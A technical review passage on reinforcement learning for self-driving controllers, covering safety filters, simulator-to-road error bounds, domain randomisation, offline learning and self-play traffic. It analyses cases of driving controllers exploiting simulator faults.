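A learner that starts from human demonstrations can explore close to them, with small noise or a KL penalty. But an action can be close to a demonstration and still be dangerous. Li and colleagues recorded 24 human drives around an obstacle with a small unmanned ground vehicle, 12 on each side. The average of the two routes would lead into the obstacle, so they used a flow model, which turns random noise into actions and can represent both routes. When they then blocked one side, the imitation-trained controller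 completed only 85% of its test drives safely, because a path towards the blocked side still resembled half of the demonstrations.

Further training can also ruin a good start. In their simulated experiments, the controller reached its destination safely in 70% of drives after imitation, but in only 42% after further training on value estimates alone. One likely reason is that a critic can overrate actions that are missing from its data, and the controller then moves towards them. Cal-QL, an earlier method, lowers the estimated values of the controller's proposed actions, but stops once they fall to the return b that the recorded driving earned. Li and colleagues replace this sudden stop with a gradual one, in which the strength of the downward push is

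Φ((Q − b) / σ)

where Q is the predicted return of the action, σ the predicted spread of returns and Φ the cumulative normal probability, as in expected improvement. With b = 6 and σ = 2, an action with Q = 8 gets 84% of the full push and one with Q = 5 gets 31%. Without any such correction, the success rate of their complete method fell from 100% to 92%.

### How a learner comes to depend on its filter

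Suppose the lane keeper proposes to steer into a parked van and the filter steers around it. If the program credits the good result to the proposed action, the controller learns to steer towards vans. Crediting the executed action avoids this, but training still does little to discourage proposals that the filter always repairs. The controller then needs the filter permanently, and each correction is another chance for the filter's model to be wrong.

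*FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter together with a controller, tests this. When the controller's training didn't account for the filter's corrections, its return fell. Safety also declined slightly, possibly because the controller proposed more unsafe actions.

The method in *Beyond Safe Execution*, called SOAR-Flow, deals with this dependence directly. The controller proposes a point up to 10 m ahead, the filter certifies or replaces it, and a predictive controller steers towards the result. The program stores both the proposed and the executed action and credits the reward to the executed one. Whenever the filter intervened, training also moves the controller's proposal towards the correction. A further network predicts how much the controller will need the filter from now on:

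P = (1 − γ) · E[ι₀ + γι₁ + γ²ι₂ + …]

Each ι is 1 if the filter corrects the action at that step and 0 otherwise, so P lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three corrections in a row followed by none give P = 0.27. Training steers the controller away from actions with a high P, such as entering a bend from a position that will soon require a correction. As the predicted need for corrections falls, the program keeps the filter on but gives this training less weight, because a correction is safe but not necessarily the best action.

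| Training in simulation | Steps the filter corrected | Safe arrivals without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.33% | 70.0% |
| Further training on value estimates alone | 37.11% | 42.0% |
| SOAR-Flow without learning from corrections | 4.98% | 86.4% |
| SOAR-Flow without the predictor | 1.98% | 91.6% |
| Complete SOAR-Flow | 0.72% | 100.0% |

The tests without the filter still used the predictive controller to follow the proposed path. SOAR-Flow's safety cost during training was 0.18, so a few violations occurred despite the filter. It also drove barely better than a fixed controller with the same safety checks and no learning, which arrived safely every time and had a return of 350.0, compared with SOAR-Flow's 352.3. In simulation, the main benefit was that the controller needed less correction.

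Li and colleagues ran 20 test drives per task on the real vehicle. With one side of the obstacle blocked, the filter corrected 0.68% of the steps after SOAR-Flow training, compared with 4.31% after imitation alone. On a figure-of-eight course, the SOAR-Flow controller took 15.36 seconds, against 16.72 for the fixed controller, and kept slightly more clearance. On a course it had never practised, it completed 19 of 20 drives, while the fixed controller completed 17 and the imitation-trained one 11. Its two-drive lead over the fixed controller could easily be chance, but the improvement over imitation is probably real.

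Li and colleagues describe no moving traffic on these obstacle courses. They also don't report how many collisions or near misses occurred while the real vehicle was learning. A public authority deciding whether to approve such a trial would need that number most, because it would show how often the filter failed during exploration.

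## How does confining exploration to a simulator change the learning problem?

In a simulator, a car can crash thousands of times during training without hurting anyone, so the learner needs neither a filter nor a safety driver. But it learns to drive well in the simulator, and what it learns can work badly on a real road.

### Two objectives

Let J_sim(θ) be the expected return of a controller in the simulator and J_real(θ) its expected return on the road. The learner searches for

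θ_sim = the θ that maximises J_sim(θ)

while the designer cares about J_real(θ_sim). Because all of the learner's data comes from the simulator, it can't notice when an update raises J_sim and lowers J_real.

A crash during training on a real road lowers the return and can also hurt someone, so engineers restrict exploration whatever the reward function contains. In a simulator, a crash only lowers the return, so the reward alone must account for how harmful a real crash would be.

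Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this when they trained a controller in a racing game known for its realistic physics. With a reward for progress along the track and nothing else, the controller didn't brake for sharp bends and ground along the walls instead. They then tried a fixed deduction for touching a wall. Depending on its size, the controller either ignored it or braked fully and stood still. A deduction that grows with the square of the speed finally worked:

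r = progress − c · v² while the car touches a wall, and r = progress otherwise

Discounting had made the problem worse, because it gives the time saved by not braking more weight than the crash that follows.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, varied the collision penalty from car to car. They trained a planner with PPO on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. All the moving cars in the simulation ran the same network, but each had a random collision coefficient C between 0 and 1, and the penalty for a collision at speed v was C · (1 + 0.1v). A car received a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint, or roughly every five seconds. At 10 m/s, the highest coefficient made the collision penalty equal to the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a car with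 a coefficient below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs of cars include one.

Training in a simulator delays the physical danger until the controller first drives on a road. By then it no longer learns from its mistakes, so any dangerous fault that remains is in every car running the controller until engineers find and fix it.

### The simulation lemma

For a fixed controller, a result called the simulation lemma limits how far the two returns can differ. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

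|V_real − V_sim| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the expected return from a given starting state, ε_R is the largest error in the simulator's rewards, and ε_T is the largest L1 error in its predictions of the next state. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. If a lorry brakes with a probability of 1.05% on the road and 1.00% in the simulator, the probabilities of braking and not braking are each off by 0.0005, so the L1 error is 0.001.

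Suppose the rewards are exact, γ is 0.99 and the L1 error is 0.001 per step. The bound is then

0.99 × 0.001 / (2 × 0.01²) = 4.95

out of a maximum return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The factor 1 − γ appears squared because an error can occur at any step and can then affect all the rewards after it.

Lobel and Parr show that the classic formula overstates the possible error. It assumes that the simulator misplaces a fresh share of probability at every step, and over a long drive these shares add up to more than the whole. They instead track how much the two distributions still overlap. The overlap shrinks at each step by a factor of 1 − ε_T/2 at worst, which leads to

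|V_real − V_sim| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound exactly, so improving on it requires knowing more about the simulator. With γ = 0.99 and exact rewards, the two formulas compare as follows.

| L1 error per step | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 247.5 | 71.2 |

The classic bound in the last row is useless, since no return can be off by more than 100.

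Even the tight bound is too loose to certify a car. The bound is reached when one world gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other has a probability of ε_T/2 per step of entering a state with no reward from then on. The second world is like a road with a kind of crash that the simulator lacks. If the L1 error ε_T is 0.001, the car crashes on average once in 2,000 steps, or every 200 seconds at ten steps a second. Yet a controller that never crashed in the simulator would score less than 5 points out of 100 lower on this road. To limit such crashes to one per 100,000 km at 50 km/h, the L1 error would have to stay below about 0.00000003 in every state, and no one can measure a simulator that precisely.

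The L1 error can also reach its maximum when the simulator is nearly right. If a simulator without randomness places the car a millimetre from its true position, it never predicts the exact next state, so its L1 error is 2 and the tight bound is 99. Lobel and Parr mention results that use other measures of similarity, including one for systems where nearby states lead to nearby states. But traffic isn't always smooth in this sense, because a centimetre can separate a near miss from a collision.

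### Why optimisation widens the gap

A learner picks its controller because of a high score in the simulator, and this makes the score less trustworthy. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good on the road, and their simulated scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each score is right on average, but the highest one probably belongs to a candidate with a large error in its favour. For n candidates, the average size of the winning error is

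n · ∫ x · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

a formula that follows from *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). It gives 0.85 points for three candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner among 100 therefore looks about 2.5 points better than it is.

Smith and Winkler described this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). According to the corrected table in their *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), the winner among three options looks 0.85 standard deviations too good if all three have the same true value, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. The bias is therefore largest when the candidates are close, as successive versions of a controller often are late in training.

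Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the 100 candidates' true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will score about 3.5 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. The winner is still the right choice, but its score should come down by about 1.8 points.

The source of an error in simulated test results matters more than its size, because the source determines how the error can be found. Some errors occur because the test scenarios happened to be unusually easy or hard, and a second test on new scenarios exposes them. Others come from the simulator itself, which might give tyres too much grip in the wet. That error recurs in every new scenario, so only data from real driving can reveal it.

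Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. Let ξ stand for physical properties such as mass and friction, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be a controller's average return in n simulators with randomly drawn values of ξ. Then

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ)

where J(θ) is the average over all possible values of ξ. The controller that does best in the n simulators scores at least as high there as the truly best controller does, and the latter's score is right on average. The bias holds even when the errors in ξ average out to zero, and its expected size can only stay the same or shrink as n grows. Muratore and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. They compare a candidate with controllers optimised for the sampled simulators and stop when the estimated difference is small enough. Controllers they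 trained this way could balance a ball and a pendulum on real laboratory machines without further training.

The simulation lemma also has a version for optimised controllers. Let π* be the best controller on the road and π_sim the best in the simulator. The loss from using π_sim on the road splits into three differences:

J_real(π*) − J_real(π_sim) = [J_real(π*) − J_sim(π*)] + [J_sim(π*) − J_sim(π_sim)] + [J_sim(π_sim) − J_real(π_sim)]

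The middle difference is at most zero because no controller scores higher than π_sim in the simulator. Each of the other two differences compares the same controller in the simulator and on the real road, so the lemma bounds each one, and the total loss can be as much as twice the bound. In the example with an L1 error of 0.001, this raises the maximum loss from 4.7 points to 9.4.

### How a learner finds a simulator's faults

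Random errors mislead a learner only when it happens to pick a candidate that scored well by chance, but a fault in the simulator is present on every drive. If exploration noise once takes the car into a situation where the simulator gives too high a return, the next update makes the same behaviour more likely, because a policy gradient does not distinguish this extra return from extra return earned by better driving.

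In Sisask and colleagues' early experiments, the simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator put no limit on tyre friction. After they added a limit, cars that entered a bend too fast ran wide. Their map represents a traffic light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the reward deducts points for crossing the line on red. To avoid this penalty, the planner learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line.

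They found this behaviour after moving the planner to CARLA, where they inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to it. The rest probably occurred because the two simulators define a violation differently. The training simulator penalised a car only if it touched the line on red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light changes, so a planner that has learned to follow a traffic rule in one simulator can still violate it in another.

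Racing games have produced similar behaviour for years. After Fuchs and colleagues' controller ground along the walls, *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) kept the same reward deduction for hitting walls so that its controller wouldn't save time that way. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) still deducts reward to discourage the car from bouncing off barriers to change direction quickly. Hitting a wall in the game mainly slows the car, so it can still be the fastest way around a bend, but on a real track it could wreck the car.

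Engineers caught all these faults because the results looked absurd. If a simulator gave tires slightly too much grip in the rain, that would also raise the score, but the driving would look normal. None of these controllers has driven a real car, so we know that learners exploit simulator faults but not how often that leads to crashes on roads.

### What a simulator adds

A simulator can reset, so the controller's mistakes aren't permanent. It can also return to the second before a crash and let the controller try another action, which makes it easier to work out which action caused the crash.

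A simulator can also run many drives at once. Fuchs and colleagues used four PlayStation 4 consoles with 20 cars each, and their controllers covered about 946,000 km in 56 to 73 hours of training. A single car at the same speed would have needed about seven months. Sisask and colleagues ran 16,384 simulations in parallel on one graphics processor, and one of their planners gained 630 years of driving experience in just over a week.

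Designers can also make rare situations common. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, the traffic lights are off in half of the drives and otherwise change at random after 0.5 to 10 seconds, and some pedestrians cross the road away from crosswalks. This gives the planner far more practice with confusing junctions than ordinary traffic would, but J_sim then reflects traffic much more unusual than Tartu's.

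A simulator also has access to the true state of the world. The program can measure exactly how close the car came to a cyclist, even if the cyclist was hidden from the car's sensors. The critic can safely use this information because the car doesn't need the critic after training. But a controller that depends on perfect information won't have it on a real road. Sisask and colleagues' planner receives the exact positions of other vehicles, and they call this a fundamental limitation of their work, because walls hide real vehicles and real detectors make errors.

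### What a simulator can't add

More simulated driving never reveals an event that nobody modelled. If no simulated child can run after a ball, that event has zero probability in J_sim and doesn't affect its gradient. Oversampling doesn't help, because designers can only oversample events they have thought of.

Leaving something out of the controller's input can cause similar problems. Sisask and colleagues kept their planner from sensing CARLA's light poles because the simulator represents each pole as a box that extends over the road. The planner occasionally drove into the poles.

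A controller may still handle an event that its simulator didn't model. One that has learned to brake for cars, bicycles and pedestrians may also brake for a sofa that has fallen onto the road. Whether it does depends on how it generalises, and a simulator without sofas can't test that.

### Fitting the simulator and randomising it

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Engineers record how a real car responds to its commands, then choose the physical properties ξ that best reproduce the recordings:

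ξ̂ = the ξ that minimises Σ |sₜ₊₁ − f_ξ(sₜ, aₜ)|²

where f_ξ is the simulator's prediction of the next state. This works only for properties that affect the recordings. In a simple friction model, a car that corners at 3 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of about 0.31. If the recordings contain nothing harsher, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.9 fit them equally well. The difference would show up only when the car begins to slide, which careful drivers avoid.

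Domain randomisation accepts this uncertainty. The program draws new values of ξ for each drive from a distribution p, so the learner maximises an average over many simulators:

J_DR(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Worst-case training instead maximises the return in the least favourable simulator:

J_worst(θ) = the lowest J(θ, ξ) over all the permitted ξ

The choice between them can greatly change how the controller drives. Suppose a controller has to pick one speed for a bend with a radius of 30 m. Its return is its speed in m/s if it gets round the bend and −100 if it slides off. The fastest safe speed is 15.3 m/s on a dry road (friction coefficient 0.8), 12.1 m/s on a wet one (0.5) and 7.7 m/s on an icy one (0.2).

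| Speed | Dry | Wet | Icy | Average (90% dry, 9% wet, 1% icy) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 15 | −100 | −100 | 3.5 | −100 |
| 12 m/s | 12 | 12 | −100 | 10.9 | −100 |
| 7 m/s | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A controller trained only in a dry simulator learns to drive at 15 m/s. Domain randomisation, which maximises the average score across surfaces, lowers the speed to 12 m/s, but the car still crashes on every icy road. Worst-case training lowers it to 7 m/s. The speed with the best average depends on the surface frequencies and crash penalty that the designer chooses. It becomes 7 m/s if the three surfaces are equally common in training, or if the original frequencies are kept and the crash penalty exceeds 488 points.

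Even a little randomisation can determine whether a planner works in a different simulator. Sisask and colleagues multiply every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which differ from car to car. Without these factors, their planners steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. Because CARLA is also a simulator, this isn't evidence about a real car.

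*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) also gives some theoretical support for randomisation. It shows that, if the set of simulators is finite or satisfies a smoothness condition, the average loss per step compared with the best controller for the real environment approaches zero as the drive gets longer. A controller with a memory could achieve this by working out from the car's first responses how slippery the road is, and then adapting. But a car may crash fatally on the first icy bend, before the controller has adapted. The result also does not cover roads that are unlike every simulator in the set.

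Someone also has to choose the distribution p. According to *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019), earlier projects chose it by hand and kept it fixed during training. The paper instead optimises p on two levels. On the inner level, PPO trains a controller in simulators drawn from p. On the outer level, the cross-entropy method adjusts p so that the resulting controllers do well in the real environment. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) also adapts the distribution using returns from the real system. Both methods try each new p by running an untested controller on the real machine, so they reintroduce some physical exploration.

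Worst-case training doesn't depend on how often each simulator's conditions occur, but the most extreme simulator then determines how the car drives everywhere. If engineers added a sheet of ice with a friction coefficient of 0.05, the fastest safe speed in the bend would be 3.8 m/s, and the controller would drive that slowly on dry days too. Muratore and colleagues associate this worst-case focus with robust control, and contrast it with domain randomisation, which takes the whole range of values into account. A designer could compromise by maximising the average return in the worst 10% of simulators, which is CVaR applied to simulators instead of scenarios.

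### Staying close to human driving

Another remedy is to keep the simulator unchanged and train the controller to stay close to human driving, for instance with a KL penalty. This would discourage many exploits, such as swinging into the oncoming lane to get around a red light, because human drivers seldom do such things.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PerlAD*, use a simpler version that deducts the distance between the simulated drive and one recorded from an expert program in CARLA. On ten difficult CARLA routes, their planner had a driving score of 74.00 and 0.09 collisions per 100 m with this deduction. Without it, the score fell to 65.66 and collisions rose to 0.31 per 100 m. They explain that the recordings also convey rules missing from the reward, such as slowing down at stop signs. The size of the benefit is uncertain because they tested only ten routes.

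Pulling the controller toward human driving is least reliable in states that human drivers rarely reach, and a strong pull keeps the controller from driving better than the drivers it copies.

### Learning from recorded drives alone

Offline reinforcement learning involves no exploration. The learner trains on a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Unlike behaviour cloning, it uses the rewards, so it can learn to avoid a recorded driver's mistakes.

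The weakness of offline learning is that it can't test actions missing from the data. The critic has to estimate their values without that test, and the controller prefers the actions with the highest estimates, which reintroduces the winner's bias. For example, Noguchi and Yamamoto's planner chooses among 4,096 paths. If all were equally good and the critic's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, the critic would overestimate the chosen path by about 3.6 points. A learner in a simulator would eventually drive that path, get a lower return than predicted and correct its critic, but an offline learner can't drive the path to discover the error.

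Noguchi and Yamamoto pull their planner towards expert driving, with a weight α that sets the strength of the pull. They tested it in a photorealistic simulator, on ordinary scenes and on 20 scenes in which another vehicle creates a sudden hazard.

| Weight α of the pull | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, hazard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 87.3% |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| 0.2 | 46.5% | 28.1% |
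| 0.4 | 55.3% | 35.9% |
| 1.0 | 45.6% | 48.8% |
| Imitating the expert, without rewards | 31.8% | 38.2% |

Without the pull, the planner was nearly useless. With the pull weighted at 0.1, it did better than imitation on both measures, so it learned something from the rewards. But it still collided in 51.1% of the ordinary scenes.

These results also depended on data that a road fleet wouldn't have. Noguchi and Yamamoto added noise to the paths of imitation-trained planners and recorded them driving in the simulator, so the data included many collisions. With α = 0.2, the planner collided in 45.0% of the hazard scenes after training on mildly noisy drives, 69.4% after training on very noisy ones, and 28.1% after training on a mixture. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that very random data makes driving straight on look good by comparison, even when the car should stop.

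PerlAD combines recorded data with a small amount of simulation. It takes the camera images and starting positions from recorded drives, tries 32 target speeds at each recorded moment and simulates the next two seconds. The scoring deducts 30 points for hitting a vehicle and 50 for hitting a pedestrian, and adds at most 1 for progress. A learned model predicts how other road users would respond to the car's plan. To test this model, Gao and colleagues changed the car's speed in 200 recorded situations, so that it braked suddenly or pulled out from standstill. The predicted road users collided with the car in 70 cases, compared with 147 and 166 for the two alternatives.

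The planner's scores improved as more of the training samples used these predicted reactions, but the gains levelled off at about 30%. Gao and colleagues attribute the plateau to the recorded images, which cover too few of the situations the planner meets when it drives itself. The planner can learn that braking harder would have avoided a collision, but it never sees the road from where the car would have stopped.

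## How do simulated traffic and sensors shape what is learned?

After every action, a driving simulator has to compute what other road users do next and what the car's sensors would then detect. PerlAD's simulator computed only the road users' behavior. Unrealistic traffic can harm training as much as unrealistic images, because a controller that learns by trial and error adapts to the simulated drivers around it.

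### Four kinds of simulated driver

Suppose the car wants to merge in front of a van. The designers have to choose what controls the van.

| Traffic | What the van does | What the controller can wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Repeats its recorded movement | Nobody ever reacts to it |
| Rule-based driver | Keeps its lane and brakes for whatever is ahead | Any gap opens if it cuts in |
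| Learned traffic | Moves as a network predicts from recordings | Unusual situations turn out as the network guesses |
| Self-play | Runs a copy of the same controller | Every driver shares its habits |

In log replay, a controller that merges two seconds later than the recorded human may get hit by a van that repeats its recorded motion and doesn't brake. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call some of these collisions effectively unavoidable. They therefore separately report at-fault collisions, in which the other vehicle was in front and the controlled car was moving towards it. Log replay can also make driving too easy. If the recorded van slowed to let the human in, it also slows for a controller that forces its way in at the same moment.

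Cornelisse and colleagues trained controllers against replayed traffic. When tested against replayed traffic, the controllers had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of drives. When copies of these controllers drove all the cars, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%.

The usual rule-based driver is the intelligent driver model (IDM), which physicists published in 2000. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give its acceleration as

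dv/dt = a · [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

where v is the speed, v₀ the desired speed, a the maximum acceleration, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap the driver wants. The exponent δ sets how quickly the acceleration fades near the desired speed. Take a van at 10 m/s with v₀ = 15 m/s, a = 1.5 m/s², δ = 4 and s* = 20 m. With a gap of 40 m it accelerates at 0.8 m/s². If a car cuts in and leaves only 10 m, it brakes at 4.8 m/s². It does so every time, because the formula has no term for a driver who is distracted or unwilling to give way.

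Traffic learned from recordings is more lifelike than rule-based or self-play traffic. SMART, a network trained this way, predicts the next half second of movement for every road user at once. Distelzweig and colleagues scored several traffic models by how closely their speeds, distances and positions match recordings. Recorded traffic scored 0.80, SMART 0.74, the rule-based IDM 0.67 and plain self-play 0.64.

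Simulated drivers that resemble humans can still crash. When SMART controlled every road user in tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, it collided in 6.1% of drives, despite training on 52 days of recordings. A controller that practises in such traffic will sometimes meet crashes caused by prediction errors. Running a large network for every simulated driver is also slow. An earlier project that used SMART to guide self-play ran for 1 billion training steps, compared with 20 billion in Cornelisse and colleagues' work.

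Self-play, in which copies of the controller drive the other cars, needs no recordings of driving, and the traffic becomes more skilled as the controller does. But several conventions may work equally well among copies. If every copy passes obstacles on the left, none crashes, and the reward is no higher for passing on the side that local drivers use. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a controller rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

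### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a system that trains a driving controller through large-scale self-play. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 6,000 years of driving at an average of 30 km/h. Sisask and colleagues report that in a long test in Gigaflow's own simulator, the controller drove more than 3 million km between incidents (collisions or departures from the road).

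The other cars in that test ran the same controller, so the 3 million km figure measures how reliably the copies cooperate. It doesn't predict how often the controller would crash among human drivers, who may brake late or refuse to yield.

However, Gigaflow's copies varied in how they drove. As in the simulator of Sisask and colleagues, each car had its own random reward weights, which the network received as input. This method, called reward conditioning, forces a controller to cope with many driving styles while training only one network. It probably explains why Gigaflow also did well in other simulators.

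### What went wrong in the Tartu reproduction

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues reported an attempt to reproduce the approach on the map of Tartu. They compared two networks with Gigaflow, though they did not aim to match its benchmark scores. One was a Transformer, and the other, Deep Sets, pools information about nearby objects before choosing an action. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 100.

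| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Recorded Waymo scenes with IDM traffic | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

Much of the difference in CARLA came from wrong turns, getting stuck and ignoring traffic rules. The policies left their route in 45% of the scenarios and got stuck in 17%. Crashes with other road users explain little of the difference. Across all three sets of routes, the Transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, roughly as many as Gigaflow.

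A controller that trains among copies of itself can learn to rely on other drivers to cooperate, as some of the standstills show. When the planner pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both cars braked in time, but then neither made room for the other. In the Waymo scenes, Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures. In 11% of them the planner moved into another car's lane and was hit, and in another 14% it ran into a vehicle that had braked. They conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of others.

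Copies of the planner also learned to share a junction without relying on its road markings. In 63 constructed scenarios on the Tartu map, one car approached on a main road and another from a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When Sisask and colleagues hid the line from the planner, its behaviour changed in only one scenario. A human driver on the side road would normally wait, and a driver on the main road would expect that.

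In CARLA, the planner similarly broke stop-sign rules because the training reward did not penalise crossing a stop line. In 62% of 117 recorded violations, the planner had nobody to yield to. In 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the proper place. In the remaining 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

Pedestrians in the training simulator followed fixed paths, so the planner couldn't learn from them how people respond to a car. On the Tartu map, the planner stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of cases.

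These failures don't show that Gigaflow's method is unsound. Gigaflow's network is about ten times larger than the Tartu networks, and it trained on variants of CARLA's maps, while they weren't trained on any CARLA town. The Transformer also trained on only 57 years of simulated experience, about a hundredth of the estimate for Gigaflow. More experience alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Deep Sets network had 630 years and finished less of each CARLA route than the Transformer. Gigaflow also ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe it modelled traffic lights much as they did.

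### More practice with the same partners

If a controller depends too much on its training partners' habits, longer training with them may not help. In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues tested this with PPO controllers that trained in self-play for up to 10¹¹ agent steps, or about 317 years of driving at ten steps a second. One controller had a simple reward for reaching its goal without crashing or leaving the road. The other had a more complex reward that also covered comfort and lane keeping.

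On 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings, the controller with the simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions against self-play traffic. Against IDM traffic, its collision rate was about ten times as high and didn't steadily improve during training. The gap was wider with the complex reward.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play controllers overfit to their training partners. Their benchmark scores, which are out of 100 and cover the same busy scenes, suggest a second cause. PDM is the rule-based planner that rates its own candidate paths, and the hybrid planner uses PPO only when PDM finds no acceptable path.

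| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trained in self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| PDM and PPO combined | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 |

PPO's score falls by 22% when IDM drivers replace the self-play traffic. The same change lowers the scores of PDM, which never trained against any traffic, and SMART, which learned from recordings, by 17% each. IDM traffic therefore seems harder for every planner in these scenes, perhaps because self-play cars are better at getting out of the way. Overfitting to self-play traffic may explain only part of PPO's drop.

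SMART had its best score in log replay, probably because it drives like the human the recorded traffic was reacting to. On the busy scenes, PPO scored higher than PDM and SMART in every kind of traffic. But on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes with IDM traffic, PDM scored 63.7 and PPO 58.8. A cautious rule-based planner is good enough for most recorded driving, so tests on ordinary scenes are a poor measure of how well a controller negotiates.

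The results also don't contradict Gigaflow's strong performance against IDM drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues credit reward conditioning for Gigaflow's robustness and say its drawback is its huge training budget. Designers also have to choose the range of reward weights.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Human recordings could tell the controller which conventions to adopt. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues reported on how much data this takes. They first trained a small network, called the anchor, to copy human drivers. They then trained a new controller in self-play and penalised it for departing from the anchor:

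loss = PPO loss + λ · E[KL(anchor ‖ controller)], with λ = 0.075

The expectation covers the states the controller itself reaches. Because the anchor comes first in the divergence, the penalty is largest when the controller almost never takes an action that is likely under the anchor. Suppose the anchor waits at a narrow gap half the time and otherwise drives on. The divergence is 1.61 if the controller waits only 1% of the time and 0.02 if it waits 40% of the time.

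The smallest useful anchor learned from 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes of driving. On its own, it completed only 37% of test drives without colliding or leaving the road. The controller that learned with its help completed 96.8%.

Cornelisse and colleagues also varied the number of maps used for self-play, each taken from one nine-second recording. The percentages are at-fault collision rates in the 200 test scenes with the most interaction.

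| Maps | IDM traffic, no human data | IDM traffic, 30 minutes | Log replay, no human data | Log replay, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 2.6% |

With 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving data nearly halved collisions against IDM traffic. Adding maps helped far more. Without human data, the collision rate fell from 42.8% with 10 maps to 3.8% with 50,000. With 10,000 or more maps, the human data made no clear difference against IDM traffic. The reported standard errors at those map counts are about 0.4 percentage points, but they are calculated as if the ten runs of each scene were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

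The benefit against replayed humans lasted longer, as one would expect if the car learns human conventions from the recordings. On 10,000 ordinary test scenes with replayed traffic, 30 minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. But the car left the road in 1.4% of drives instead of 0.6%, so the share of fully successful drives barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%.

The anchor changed how the car drove more than it changed its success rate. The car reached its goal in 3.8 seconds on average without the anchor and 6.4 seconds with it. In their videos, Cornelisse and colleagues saw the anchored controllers keep longer gaps and yield more often at junctions. They also report milder collisions, with the share involving a speed change above 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. The 23.3% figure is doubtful because, combined with the reported shares above 1 and 5 mph, it implies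 an average change of at least 2.5 m/s, but the reported average is 2.1 m/s.

The method also takes more from recordings than the thirty-minute figure suggests. The starting positions and destinations in self-play were those of real road users in up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which are much easier to obtain than good demonstrations.

### The case for using no demonstrations

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *TerraZero* that most recorded driving is routine, so collecting more of it is a slow way to gather the dangerous situations a controller most needs to practise. Their team at the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition takes only the road maps from recorded data and generates everything else.

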